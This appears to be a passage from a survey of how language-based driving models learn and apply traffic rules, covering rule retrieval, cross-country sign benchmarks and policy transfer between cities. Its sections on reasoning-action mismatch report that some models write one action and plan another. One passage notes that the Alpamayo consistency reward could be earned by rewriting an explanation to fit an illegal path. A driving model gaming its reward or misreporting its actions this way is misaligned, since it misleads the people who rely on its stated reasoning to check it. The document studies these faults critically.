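| DriveQA only | 0.410 | 0.185 |
| BDD-OIA only | 0.707 | 0.502 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.545 |

Training on the rules alone made the model worse at choosing actions, possibly because it had adapted to DriveQA's multiple-choice format. Or it may have failed to apply the rules; the scores do not show which. Training on the driving scenes alone raised the action score by 0.153, and training on both the scenes and the rules raised it by another 0.026.

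Studying the rules therefore helped this model as a supplement to driving data but not as a replacement for it. The additional gain was small and was measured in only one model, by agreement with the labels rather than by violations on the road.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

Wei and colleagues write that models can take in knowledge from text and use it in other tasks, but conclude that models do not yet apply this knowledge effectively when making decisions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that the important evidence is whether reasoning in language improves the path the system chooses, and that accuracy on questions is not enough by itself.

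A model that knows a traffic rule can still fail to follow it, and the failure can occur at several stages. GPT-4o's results on pictures of intersections suggest that a model may know a rule but misread the scene. In DriveCombo's conflicts, models often chose the wrong action even when given a written description. A model can also choose the right action and then plan a path that does not match it. *Commit2Drive* (2026) calls this mismatch the "say-do gap" and measures it separately for decisions about speed and yielding. It also compares the stated decision with the path the car actually follows.

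*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four newer general-purpose models by having them drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, with a human ready to brake. The models received camera images and sent commands for steering and speed. Each had up to three attempts and, after each failure, wrote down what had gone wrong. The course tested whether a model could act on a rule it had just stated, though it did not test traffic law.

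Two of the models identified their mistakes fairly accurately and then repeated them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote at the start of its third attempt that it would ignore the colours of the cones and follow the continuous line on its left. It then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and failed at the same place as before, 6% of the way round. Grok 4.6's plan was to send each command before the previous one ran out, but every command on its next attempt arrived too late, probably in part because Grok typically took 12.5 seconds to issue one.

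GPT-6 Astra changed its driving after its first attempt, when it got 49% of the way round the course and concluded that it should move in shorter steps near bends, at 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second. On its second attempt it kept to those speeds throughout, checked the camera 33 times instead of 13, and finished the course. This shows that a model can state a rule in words and then drive by it. Ramabadran and colleagues ran only one series of attempts per model, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

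## Turning rule text into driving decisions

While driving, a system can also retrieve handbook passages that fit the current scene. A developer can change the rules by replacing the handbook, without retraining the model or writing a formula.

A retrieved rule must go through several steps before it affects the steering. Suppose a car set up for California is about to turn right at a red light in New York City, where that is illegal unless a sign permits it.

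| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the scene | The light is red and the car is about to turn right | The description leaves out the light or gives the state of another lane's light |
| Retrieve the rule | The passage containing the city's ban | A general passage about right turns |
| Reason about it | The turn is illegal here | The ban is only advice |
| Revise the plan | Wait for green | Turn right with care |
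| Plan the path | The path ends at the line | The path goes round the corner anyway |

An error at any step can make correct work at the other steps useless.

### LLaDA

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024) describes LLaDA, an early system of this kind that Li, Wang and colleagues developed at the chip company NVIDIA and three universities. They knew of no earlier system that used a language model to adapt driving to local traffic rules.

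LLaDA takes four texts as input: the current plan, the local driver handbook, a description of the scene and a description of anything unexpected, such as another driver honking. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, picks one or two keywords from the plan and the situation. The software finds the handbook paragraphs that contain those keywords, and GPT-4 uses the paragraphs to write a new plan. In the New York example, the plan changes from "turn right" to an instruction not to turn on red.

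A person can follow the new plan, or a planner can turn it into a path. To test the second use, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Driver, a planner built on a language model, using the Singapore recordings in nuScenes. They then tested it on the Boston recordings, with and without LLaDA's guidance.

| Measure | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path error without LLaDA (m) | 0.27 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.63 |
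| Path error with LLaDA (m) | 0.27 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| Collision rate without LLaDA (%) | 0.22 | 0.45 | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| Collision rate with LLaDA (%) | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.56 |

The average path error fell by one centimetre, and the researchers give no margin of error. Neither measure shows whether the driving was legal. LLaDA may also have had little to correct in this test. Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, and a planner on the wrong side of the road would have been several metres off, so an average error of 0.63 metres suggests that the planner mostly stayed on the correct side without help.

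Li and colleagues also gave 24 people the relevant local law and asked them to rate LLaDA's advice in eight cases. They report that raters thought the advice strictly followed the law in 70.3% of the 192 answers (135) and found it very or extremely useful in 82.8% (159). In at least 24 answers, therefore, raters found the advice very or extremely useful without judging that it strictly followed the law. Because the researchers supplied the law, the raters did not check whether LLaDA had retrieved the right passage.

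In one example from Li and colleagues, an emergency vehicle approaches a California driver from behind on a German highway. The researchers explain that American drivers all pull over to the right but that this is not the standard rule in Germany, yet LLaDA's advice is still to move right. In another example, LLaDA's instruction to keep left in Singapore is correct, but the researchers' caption wrongly describes Singapore's traffic as right-hand and California's as left-hand. A car relying on a retrieved passage with the same mistake could drive into oncoming traffic.

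A separate safety check found no dangerous advice in 50 examples each of stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and pedestrians crossing. The correct response to these situations is similar almost everywhere, so the check is weak evidence that LLaDA applies local law correctly.

### Separating law from advice

LLaDA uses one handbook, but handbooks mix binding law with advice and leave out many local rules. In *Driving with Regulation*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a system for Boston that searches parts of the city's traffic regulations, Massachusetts state law and the state driver's manual, along with 12 court cases and 10 driving customs.

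GPT-4o describes the scene from the car's camera images and writes a search query. The software turns the query and the documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finds the paragraphs closest to the query. It then searches those paragraphs sentence by sentence and keeps the five best matches. The researchers found that this worked better than searching for keywords, presumably because a rule may not contain the word a driver would use. But selecting single sentences could separate a rule from an exception in the next sentence.

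GPT-4o then selects the retrieved rules that apply and sorts them into mandatory rules and safety guidelines. An action is compliant if it breaks no mandatory rule, and safe if it also follows the guidelines. For example, the system classified accelerating towards an empty crosswalk as compliant but unsafe, and doing so with a pedestrian on the crosswalk as non-compliant. The system chooses an action that is both compliant and safe.

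Cai and colleagues described 30 test scenarios in words and paired them with possible actions, making 76 pairs. GPT-4o judged 82% of the pairs correctly without the retrieved rules and 100% with them. It chose the right action in 76% of the scenarios without the rules and 100% with them.

Retrieval corrected cases where GPT-4o rejected a legal maneuver or accepted an illegal one. Without it, the model rejected a left turn on red from a one-way street onto another, which Massachusetts allows, and accepted overtaking at an intersection, which Boston bans.

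The perfect score is limited evidence because the researchers found the scenarios by reading the same documents the system searches, Boston's regulations and the driving manual. One of their answers is also debatable. At a junction without signs, the manual tells a driver who may have the right of way to make sure the other driver is yielding. The system classed continuing at a constant speed as illegal, and the researchers counted this as correct, although the passage reads more like advice than law.

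The researchers also selected 35 real scenes from nuScenes where traffic rules mattered, and the system chose correctly in 32. In one Singapore scene, the system rejected a right turn on red after the researchers replaced Boston's rules with Singapore's, so supplying the wrong country's rules is a separate risk.

These results measure only how well the system picks from a short list of actions, such as turning left while slowing down. The list has no separate action for stopping, so a correct choice does not show that a car would stop at the limit line. On the road near the University of California, Los Angeles, a person drove while the system ran without controlling the car. Cai and colleagues describe its performance there as strong but give no accuracy figure.

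### Wrong descriptions and slow answers

Retrieval depends on the scene description. Li and colleagues tried GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and found that its descriptions were sometimes too inaccurate for LLaDA. If the description omits a sign, nothing prompts the software to look up the rule for it. LLaDA also needs someone to notice that something is unusual and ask for help, so a driver who turns illegally without realising it gets no warning.

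A sign may apply to only one lane, so even an accurate description of the sign can be incomplete. *Reasoning to Regulate* (2026) describes a model that writes out why a rule does or does not apply to a particular lane before it decides. This makes the decision easier to check, but the model still has to identify the lane correctly.

The system must also decide quickly, because a traffic light can change while it is working. Li and colleagues considered LLaDA too slow to control a car continuously. Cai and colleagues' system took an average of 2 seconds to retrieve the rules and explain its decision, or 0.67 seconds if it gave only the decision and the rule numbers. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in 2 seconds and 9 metres in 0.67 seconds.

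One solution is to have a slow language model give general guidance while a faster planner calculates the path. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that work this way, and Cai and colleagues recommend a similar division, with a decision about once a second. This suits rules that apply to a whole street, such as a speed limit, better than rules that depend on where a pedestrian is stepping.

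### Whether instructions change the driving

Even a correct and timely instruction is useless if the policy doesn't follow it. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether policies follow instructions in closed loop, using passenger requests instead of traffic laws. It ran each scene twice, changing only the request, for example from "turn left" to "go straight". Both requests were safe and legal. This closely resembles the earlier test of rule-following, with a request in place of the sign.

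A car that always turns left will obey every request to turn left, so success on one request is weak evidence that it follows instructions. For 93.2% of successful drives in the main simulator tests, the car failed the matching drive with a different request. Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA vision-language-action model, drove through reconstructed real scenes without colliding or leaving the road, but it never completed both requests in a pair.

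A low path error can hide this problem. *Cartender* (2026) reports that LMDrive, a language-guided driving model, had an average path error of 0.203 metres but fulfilled both requests in only 3.2% of pairs. Removing the instructions from another model, SimLingo, moved its path by about 2.5 metres on average, which shows that it used them, but it still failed at least one request in half of the pairs.

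In closed-loop CARLA tests, *ICR-Drive* (2026) found that minor changes to an instruction's wording could make two language-guided systems drive much worse. Handbooks phrase the same rule in many ways, so a system with this weakness might obey one state's version and mishandle another's.

None of these tests used statutes or handbook passages, and a system could respond better to laws than to passenger requests. But a policy that turns left whether or not the passenger asks is unlikely to stop turning because a "no left turn" rule appears in its input.

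### Reasons that do not match the path

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they produce a path, so researchers can directly measure how far the path departs from the reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning might think a car had obeyed the law when its path was illegal.

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compared the steering and acceleration that ten models described in text with the paths the models planned. They used unusual scenes, such as roadworks and accidents. In one example, a model wrote that its lane was partly closed and that it would slow down and steer slightly left, but its planned path went straight on at the same speed.

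At least one stated action differed from the path in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. This measure is strict because a single mismatch counts against the whole scene. When the researchers counted actions individually, 50% to 77% matched. Alpamayo 2, the newest NVIDIA model they tested, planned the best paths of the ten models, but all its stated actions matched its path in only 14% of scenes.

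Wagner and colleagues converted the models' stated actions directly into paths with a simple model of vehicle motion. These paths scored better than the original ones for eight of the ten models. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, whose original paths scored better. The scores measured similarity to reference paths and comfort in an open-loop test, so they do not show which action was legal.

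A driving model's stated reasoning can match its path without controlling it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found that the path of one model, AutoVLA, matched the direction stated in its text, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes. They then edited its reasoning, for example changing a decision to stop for a pedestrian into a statement that the way was clear. Reversing decisions moved its average path less than four centimetres further than a harmless rewording did. The camera images may have determined both the text and the path.

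Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its path responded more to edits that changed the meaning, but its end point was on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes. The end point is an imperfect measure, because a car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right could still end up on the right. Even the most effective edits shifted its path only about a fifth as much as blanking out the cameras did.

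*CausalDriveBench* (2026) also reports that inserting contradictory reasons, such as one for emergency braking and another for rapid acceleration, hardly changed the tested models' paths when the models had a view of the road or a record of their recent motion. Adding the correct traffic law to such models' written reasoning would probably have little effect on their driving.

Not every system has this weakness. GPT-6 Astra kept to the speeds it had written down for itself on the cone course, though it drove at less than walking pace. Systems like LLaDA and *Driving with Regulation* make the text or the chosen action an explicit input to the next step, which makes a mismatch easier to detect, but the planner must still carry out the instruction.

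### Feedback like an instructor's

*RefineDrive* (2026) describes training that resembles a driving instructor correcting a learner's mistake and explaining the reason. The model receives a scene and a failed path that it produced earlier, and learns to output a diagnosis of the failure followed by a corrected path. On the road, it produces a path without first diagnosing a failure.

The feedback comes from a simulator instead of a person. As in training with rewards, the model gets no correction for an illegal turn if the simulator does not check for one.

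Human corrections can come from drivers who take over when an automated system makes a mistake. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses records of these takeovers to train the system further. Drivers often react late, so the method shifts their corrections to earlier moments and teaches the system to choose among several possible paths.

These records show what the driver did but not why. If a driver brakes before a "no turn on red" sign while a cyclist is passing, the system cannot determine whether the driver braked for the sign or the cyclist. An instructor would explain the reason by saying "you can't turn here, even when the road is clear".

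### What NVIDIA reports about Alpamayo

NVIDIA publishes detailed results for its Alpamayo models, but these results measure traffic-law compliance only indirectly. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes training a model on recordings paired with written explanations of the driver's decisions. The researchers wanted explanations that named visible causes and criticised other datasets for vague reasons such as "due to traffic rules". An explanation can therefore mention a stop sign without stating what the law requires there.

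Reinforcement learning then rewards good explanations, agreement between the explanation and the path, and similarity to the human driver's path. It penalises collisions and jerky movement. The reward does not measure compliance with traffic law, although a model can learn some lawful behaviour from the drivers and the reference explanations.

Rewarding the model only for its explanations improved them but lowered their agreement with its path from 0.62 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding a reward for agreement raised the score to 0.85. In one example, the original model wrote that it would stop at a stop sign and then move off, but it stopped halfway and never continued. After the extra training, it completed the manoeuvre. However, a model can also earn this reward by changing its explanation to fit an illegal path instead of changing the path.

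The full system took 99 milliseconds to respond in road tests, so written reasoning does not have to cause a long delay. But this model did not look up rules in a handbook. Its main closed-loop test covered 75 difficult scenes and counted only how often the car left the road or came too close to another road user, so a car could run a red light at an empty junction without losing points.

NVIDIA released *Alpamayo 2 Super*, a larger model trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video, in August 2026. Its published results include a path error of 0.911 metres for the best of six predicted paths, scores for reasoning and answering questions, and a simulator score of 1.50, up from 1.37 for an earlier model. They don't include how often the model obeys signs, lights or right-of-way rules. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announces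 a public contest that measures how long a model can drive without causing an incident. Its examples of incidents are collisions and leaving the road.

According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the Alpamayo models run in data centres and serve as teachers for smaller models that carmakers can put in vehicles. A smaller model could fail to learn some of its teacher's lawful behaviour, so a compliance figure for Alpamayo would not show how a customer's car behaves, and developers would have to test the smaller model separately.

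## Reading another country's signs and rules

Developers have to check a system again for each country where it will drive, because driving that is legal in one country can be illegal in another. Signs can look different, traffic lights can change in a different order, and the law can differ on which turns are allowed and who has priority. In some countries, people also drive on the other side of the road.

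### What changes at a border

The table compares six countries, using handbooks that Ma and colleagues compiled from Wikipedia and earlier research for their GeoDrive-Bench test. The last column covers the turn that does not cross oncoming traffic (a right turn in countries that drive on the right, a left turn in the others).

| Country | Side | Stop sign | School warning sign | Turn on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
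| United States | Right | Red octagon | Yellow-green pentagon | Usually legal after a full stop |
| China | Right | Red octagon | Yellow triangle | Usually legal |
| India | Left | Red octagon | Red-bordered triangle | Legal unless a sign or signal forbids it |
| Singapore | Left | Red octagon | Red-bordered triangle | Legal only where a sign permits it |
| United Kingdom | Left | Red octagon | Red-bordered triangle | Illegal without a green arrow |
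| Japan | Left | Red inverted triangle | Yellow diamond | Illegal without a green arrow |

Signal phases differ too. British lights show red and amber together just before green, and drivers must still wait. At some British pedestrian crossings, a flashing amber light follows the red, and drivers may go if the crossing is clear. In the United States, a flashing red light means the same as a stop sign.

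Priority at junctions without signals also varies. In China, India and Singapore, drivers give way to traffic from the right unless a sign sets a different priority. The United States has many junctions with a stop sign on every approach, where the first vehicle to arrive generally goes first.

Some of these differences change only how a sign looks. Japan's stop sign, for example, requires the same stop as a red octagon. A car that already stops correctly just has to learn the new shape, so developers can retrain its perception software without changing its driving policy.

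A familiar sign or marking can also have a new meaning, which is more dangerous because its appearance doesn't indicate that the car has misread it. Double yellow lines in the middle of an American road forbid overtaking, while in Britain they run along the kerb and forbid waiting. Japan's stop sign is an inverted triangle, which means "give way" in many countries, so a car built for those roads might slow down, find the road clear and drive on without stopping.

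Other rules are not posted on signs. In Japan, the speed limit on an ordinary road is 60 km/h unless a sign gives a different one, and drivers must stop before a railway crossing unless traffic lights control it. Better cameras cannot detect such rules. The car can use satellite positioning to determine which country it is in, but it can learn what the law there requires only from instruction or local driving data.

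### An international system and an American one

Many countries' signs look alike because of the United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, agreed in Vienna in 1968. It came into force in 1978 and has 75 parties. Under Article 3, in the English text on the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv, parties accept a common system of signs, signals and markings and undertake to adopt it as soon as possible. A separate treaty, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, covers the rules of driving.

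The convention still allows more than one design for some signs. A warning sign can be a red-bordered triangle or a yellow diamond, and a stop sign can be an octagon or a circle with an inverted triangle inside.

The United States has its own standard, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices. Most US warning signs are yellow diamonds, and many other signs use words, such as "no turn on red". A car that recognises only shapes and symbols would miss the rules written in words.

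### Counting equivalent signs

The 34 Russian signs in TrafficSignBench give a rough measure of how much traffic rules overlap between countries. Smirnova and colleagues looked for equivalents in six other countries and counted a match if a sign, a road marking or a combination of them expressed the same rule, whatever it looked like.

| Country | Signs with an equivalent |
|---|---|
| Turkey | 100% |
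| United Kingdom | 97% |
| Italy | 94% |
| Germany | 91% |
| China | 91% |
| France | 84% |

Joining the treaty seems to matter less than one might expect. According to the United Nations list of parties, Turkey joined only in 2023, but the researchers used a guide to Turkish signs from 2018. The United Kingdom signed in 1968, but the list shows no ratification.

Smirnova and colleagues conclude that adapting their test to another country takes only small changes, mainly to the signs' appearance. That is reasonable for a simulator that gives the planner each sign's identity. A real car first has to recognise the sign from its appearance, which the count does not include.

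The count also leaves out warning signs, restrictions that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles, and all rules that aren't posted on signs. It does not cover the United States. Because it starts from Russian signs, it misses foreign signs that Russia lacks. For example, Singapore's sign permitting a left turn on red could not lower a country's score. The percentages therefore show how much of the existing rule code developers could reuse, but they are weak evidence of how lawfully a Russian self-driving car would drive in another country.

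### Questions that have different answers abroad

GeoDrive-Bench, which Ma and colleagues released in June 2026, tests whether vision-language models can apply local rules. It has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about real road scenes from the six countries in the first table. The questions never name the country, so a model has to infer it from clues such as number plates, signs and vehicles. This makes the test harder than driving in one respect, because a real car can look up its location.

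There are four types of question. Perception questions are about what is in the scene, prediction questions are about what will happen next, and planning questions are about what the car should do. Region questions are about a local rule or convention that may not be visible in the picture, such as the usual colour of number plates.

A large vision-language model, given the country's name and handbook, wrote about 17,000 candidate questions. To remove questions with the same answer in all six countries, the researchers held each scene fixed and substituted the other five countries' rules one at a time. They kept a question only if at least one substitution changed the correct answer. This and other checks left 5,873 questions, and a final review by Claude and human experts removed about 800 more.

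The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, plus two they trained themselves. They excluded closed models, so the results do not show what the strongest current systems can do. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when a model answered directly, when it reasoned step by step without help, and when it received the relevant handbook passage. Guessing among four options would score 25%.

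| Model | No rule | No rule, step by step | Right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 42.2 | 43.2 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.2 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 57.9 | 51.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 58.8 | 50.5 | 77.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.9 | 54.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma3 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 72.2 |
| InternVL3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, trained with handbooks | 75.7 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| InternVL3, trained with handbooks | 77.3 | 77.1 | 78.6 |

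Reasoning made five of the seven untrained models worse, while giving them the right rule helped all seven. The averages hide large differences between countries. The next table shows InternVL3's scores before training, first without a rule and then with the right one.

| Country | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 93.4 → 94.9 | 73.7 → 80.6 | 83.0 → 88.3 | 39.0 → 63.3 |
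| China | 75.3 → 73.7 | 67.2 → 71.0 | 64.7 → 83.5 | 48.6 → 63.8 |
| India | 87.3 → 86.3 | 80.1 → 75.0 | 78.8 → 72.2 | 43.3 → 68.6 |
| Singapore | 80.1 → 83.3 | 70.4 → 79.9 | 80.4 → 82.2 | 33.3 → 58.6 |
| United Kingdom | 84.2 → 84.6 | 64.0 → 58.4 | 73.8 → 75.9 | 33.8 → 62.4 |
| Japan | 17.6 → 95.8 | 62.9 → 86.7 | 84.5 → 81.8 | 27.1 → 50.5 |

The Japanese perception results stand out because five of the seven untrained models scored below 25%, so they must have consistently chosen a wrong answer. Mistaking Japan's stop sign for a give-way sign could explain this, since many of the Japanese questions are about road signs. When given the handbook passage, InternVL3 answered almost all of the Japanese questions correctly.

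However, a passage that describes the stop sign's shape reveals much of the answer. InternVL3 scored 65.5% with the right rule and no picture, but only 61.0% with the picture and no rule. The three other models tested without pictures showed the same pattern. The gains from the right rule therefore partly reflect reading comprehension.

### The wrong rule

Ma and colleagues also gave models a passage that did not apply, from elsewhere in the same country's handbook. They report that accuracy was much lower than with the right rule and conclude that models cannot tell whether a rule fits the scene. But InternVL3's combined results for all countries suggest that the wrong passage did little to lower accuracy compared with giving no rule.

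| Question type | No rule | No rule, step by step | Right rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 62.6 | 58.4 | 88.3 | 62.7 |
| Prediction | 69.6 | 63.2 | 75.8 | 59.8 |
| Planning | 76.2 | 67.1 | 81.2 | 65.2 |
| Region | 37.5 | 42.0 | 61.2 | 39.8 |

The second column is the fairest comparison because the model also had to reason step by step in the tests with a rule. The wrong rule lowered three scores by only two to three points and raised the perception score by four. With the wrong rule, InternVL3 mostly lost the benefit of the right one.

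This is a mild test, because the wrong passage was usually irrelevant rather than misleading. If a car's software failed to switch handbooks at the border, it would retrieve the previous country's rule on the same subject, which would seem to fit the scene but could contradict local law, as when the Boston system in the previous section received Singapore's rules.

Finding the right passage can be difficult too. When Qwen3-VL was given the country's whole handbook instead of one passage, its planning score fell from 83.3% to 51.5%. InternVL3 still scored 82.7% with the whole handbook.

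### Misread signs or unknown rules

To find out why models failed, Ma and colleagues sorted by hand about 500 wrong answers from InternVL3 and the version of it they had trained. They classed the errors as misreading the picture, mistaking the country, missing knowledge of the local rule or faulty reasoning. Missing knowledge of the local rule accounted for 84% of the original InternVL3's sampled errors in Japan, 77% in India and 69% in China.

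In one example, the model had to choose the format of a school warning sign. It recognised the UK, India and China from the scenes but chose a yellow diamond each time, which is wrong in all three countries.

Misreadings and gaps in knowledge are not always easy to tell apart. A model that takes Japan's stop sign for a give-way sign has detected the triangle correctly but assigned it the wrong meaning for that country. A reviewer could reasonably put the error in either category, though its effect on the car is the same.

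A test with blurred pictures also suggests that the models made little use of fine detail. Blurring makes text on signs harder to read, but it lowered the scores of the three better models in that test by only about two to three percentage points when they answered directly. A model that ignored the wording of signs would have trouble in the United States, where signs often give the rule in words.

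Even much larger models misread signs and signals. The model that wrote the questions was given the country and its handbook, but Claude reviewed its answers and judged 11% of them wrong. Of those errors, 42% were about the state of a traffic light or signal and 18% were about the identity of a sign.

### Absorbing a handbook

The two trained models learned local rules from text through a method that Ma and colleagues call DriveOPD, which starts with two copies of the same model. The teacher copy receives the picture, the question and the country's handbook, with "this country" in place of the country's name. The student copy receives only the picture and the question.

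The student writes an answer. At each word, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to every possible next word, then adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher stays unchanged. The loss at each word is:

L = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers all possible words. Suppose that, after reading the handbook, the teacher gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and "yield" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.04, and the student answers much as the teacher does without needing the handbook text.

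After this training, InternVL3 scored 77.3% without being given a rule, about the same as the original model when given the right rule. Qwen2.5-VL's score on Japanese perception rose from 16.4% to 97.2%. The standard deviation of scores across countries also fell by more than half.

This counts as instruction, since the new information came from handbook text. But the researchers trained and tested the models on the same 5,053 questions. Although the training did not include the correct answers, the student model repeatedly learned from a teacher model that had the relevant rules. The scores therefore do not show how the models would do on new scenes, let alone in a seventh country.

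The pictures for each country also came from a single dataset, so a student could have learned to recognise the camera that recorded the Japanese scenes instead of anything about Japanese roads. Testing it on pictures from a different Japanese dataset would help settle this.

### A turn that changes sides

Ma and colleagues illustrate their test with right turns on red, which they describe as generally illegal in Japan, the UK and Singapore but often legal in China and the United States. These are different manoeuvres, because people drive on the left in the first three countries, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic. The equivalent of an American right turn on red in those countries is a left turn on red.

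The comparison still holds for Japan and the UK, where left turns on red are illegal without a green arrow. Singapore allows them where signs permit. The test's detailed list of scenarios uses left turns for these countries, so the mistake may be only in the illustration.

However, the list wrongly describes turning left on red as illegal by default in India, contradicting the researchers' own Indian handbook. Under Indian Kanoon's *Section 12(1)(f) in The Motor Vehicles (Driving) Regulations, 2017* (2017), a vehicle may turn left on red unless a signal or sign prohibits it, but must first give way to traffic from the right and to pedestrians and cyclists crossing on its left. Delhi Traffic Police give drivers the same advice. A recent change in the law cannot explain the error, because The Gazette of India's *Motor Vehicles (Driving) Regulations, 2017* (2017) is dated 23 June 2017.

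The researchers used the list to select scenes and check answers, so the answer key may be wrong for some questions about Indian turns. The effect on India's score is probably small, because its questions mostly concern pedestrians and overtaking. The mistake also shows a risk of teaching a car from a handbook, since a model that learned this entry perfectly would hold up traffic at Indian lights.

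### Training on Chinese roads

GeoDrive-Bench consists of questions about rules. In *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether what a model learns from one country's driving data carries over to others. They collected 3,847 hours of online driving videos from 63 countries and regions. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on 200,000 examples from China and tested it on data from elsewhere. They also trained a second model only on data from countries that drive on the right and tested it on data from countries that drive on the left.

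The table compares these models with one trained and tested on data from a mix of countries. "Correct action" is the percentage of cases in which the model named the driver's next action, such as braking or turning left. The planning score, from 0 to 100, combines this with the accuracy of the predicted path and motion.

| Training | Test | Correct action | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Europe | 12.7 | 57.6 |
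| China | Japan and South Korea | 12.8 | 57.4 |
| China | United States | 11.7 | 59.7 |
| China | Other countries | 12.7 | 63.4 |
| Drives on the right | Drives on the left | 11.0 | 58.5 |
| Mixed | Mixed | 29.5 | 51.2 |

The models described foreign scenes about as well as the mixed model did, but they were poor at naming the driver's action. Random guessing would score about 11% if each answer combines one of three speed changes with one of three directions. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing an action depends more on local conventions than predicting a path does.

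The evidence for that is weak. The paper does not report how the China-trained model performed in China, so it may have been just as poor at naming actions there. Its planning scores abroad were also higher than the mixed model's, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that planning suffered most from the change of region.

Like other comparisons with recorded driving, this test does not measure whether a path is legal. It traces each path from the car's own starting position, so a model that predicts "straight ahead" can score well without having learned which side of the road the law requires.

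## Moving a driving policy to another country

A model can answer questions about foreign signs correctly and still drive badly abroad, so researchers have also tested driving policies on foreign roads in simulation. Two studies from 2026 had opposite results. In one, cars trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, stayed on the left in Boston and collided head-on. In the other, cars that practised only on maps with right-hand traffic drove about as well in Singapore as cars whose training included Singapore.

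### From Singapore to Boston

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) began with policies that copy human drivers. They took 4,000 nine-second scenes per city from the nuPlan recordings, 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. Each policy receives the car's speed and destination and the positions of nearby vehicles, lanes and road edges, but no camera images. Ten times a second, it chooses a small change in position and heading.

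In the closed-loop tests, copies of the policy drove all the moving vehicles. The success rate is the share of cars that came within two metres of their destination in nine seconds. The realism score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the cars' speeds, gaps, collisions and distances from the road edge match those of recorded local drivers.

In one Boston scene, a car using the Singapore policy drifted into the oncoming lane on its left and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. Three of the four cars collided, two left the road, and none reached its destination.

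The researchers' remedy, called NOMAD, is practice on a map of the new city. Software places cars on the map's lanes, facing the direction of travel, and gives each one a destination further along the connected lanes. The policy then trains by self-play. It earns 1 point for arriving and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. In simplified form, training increases:

J = R − 0.08 × D

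R is the reward, and D measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved from those of the original, copied policy. The D term keeps the driving human-like. When the researchers gave it more weight, the cars drove more realistically but reached their destinations less often. After this training, all four cars in the Boston scene kept right and reached their destinations.

The next table shows results in Singapore. The range for NOMAD covers versions of the policy saved at different points in training.

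| Policy | Success rate | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its starting speed and direction | 19.5% | 0.615 |
| Copied Boston drivers | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Copied Singapore drivers | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| Copied Boston drivers, then practised on the Singapore map | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded human paths | 88.3% | 0.806 |

The human paths fall short of 100% because the researchers rebuilt them from the policy's limited set of moves.

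Only part of NOMAD's gain comes from adapting to a foreign city. In Singapore, the policy that copied Singapore drivers reached its destination in only 55.5% of cases, and the policy that copied Boston drivers did about 13 points worse. NOMAD added at least 45 points, so much of its gain must have come from correcting faults that copying produces even without a change of city.

The local map did matter, though. When the researchers gave the Boston policy the same kind of practice in Boston instead, its driving in Singapore improved much less. Adding 3,200 recordings of Singapore drivers to the training improved results only modestly over NOMAD.

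### How much the side of the road matters

Most failures abroad were not collisions. The table gives the percentage of drives that failed in each way, before and after practice on the local map.

| Failure | Boston policy in Singapore | After practice | Singapore policy in Boston | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 33.3 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| Collided | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
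| Left the road and collided | 2.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Ran out of time | 20.5 | 6.5 | 33.3 | 9.7 |
| All failures | 57.7 | 7.7 | 63.3 | 13.6 |

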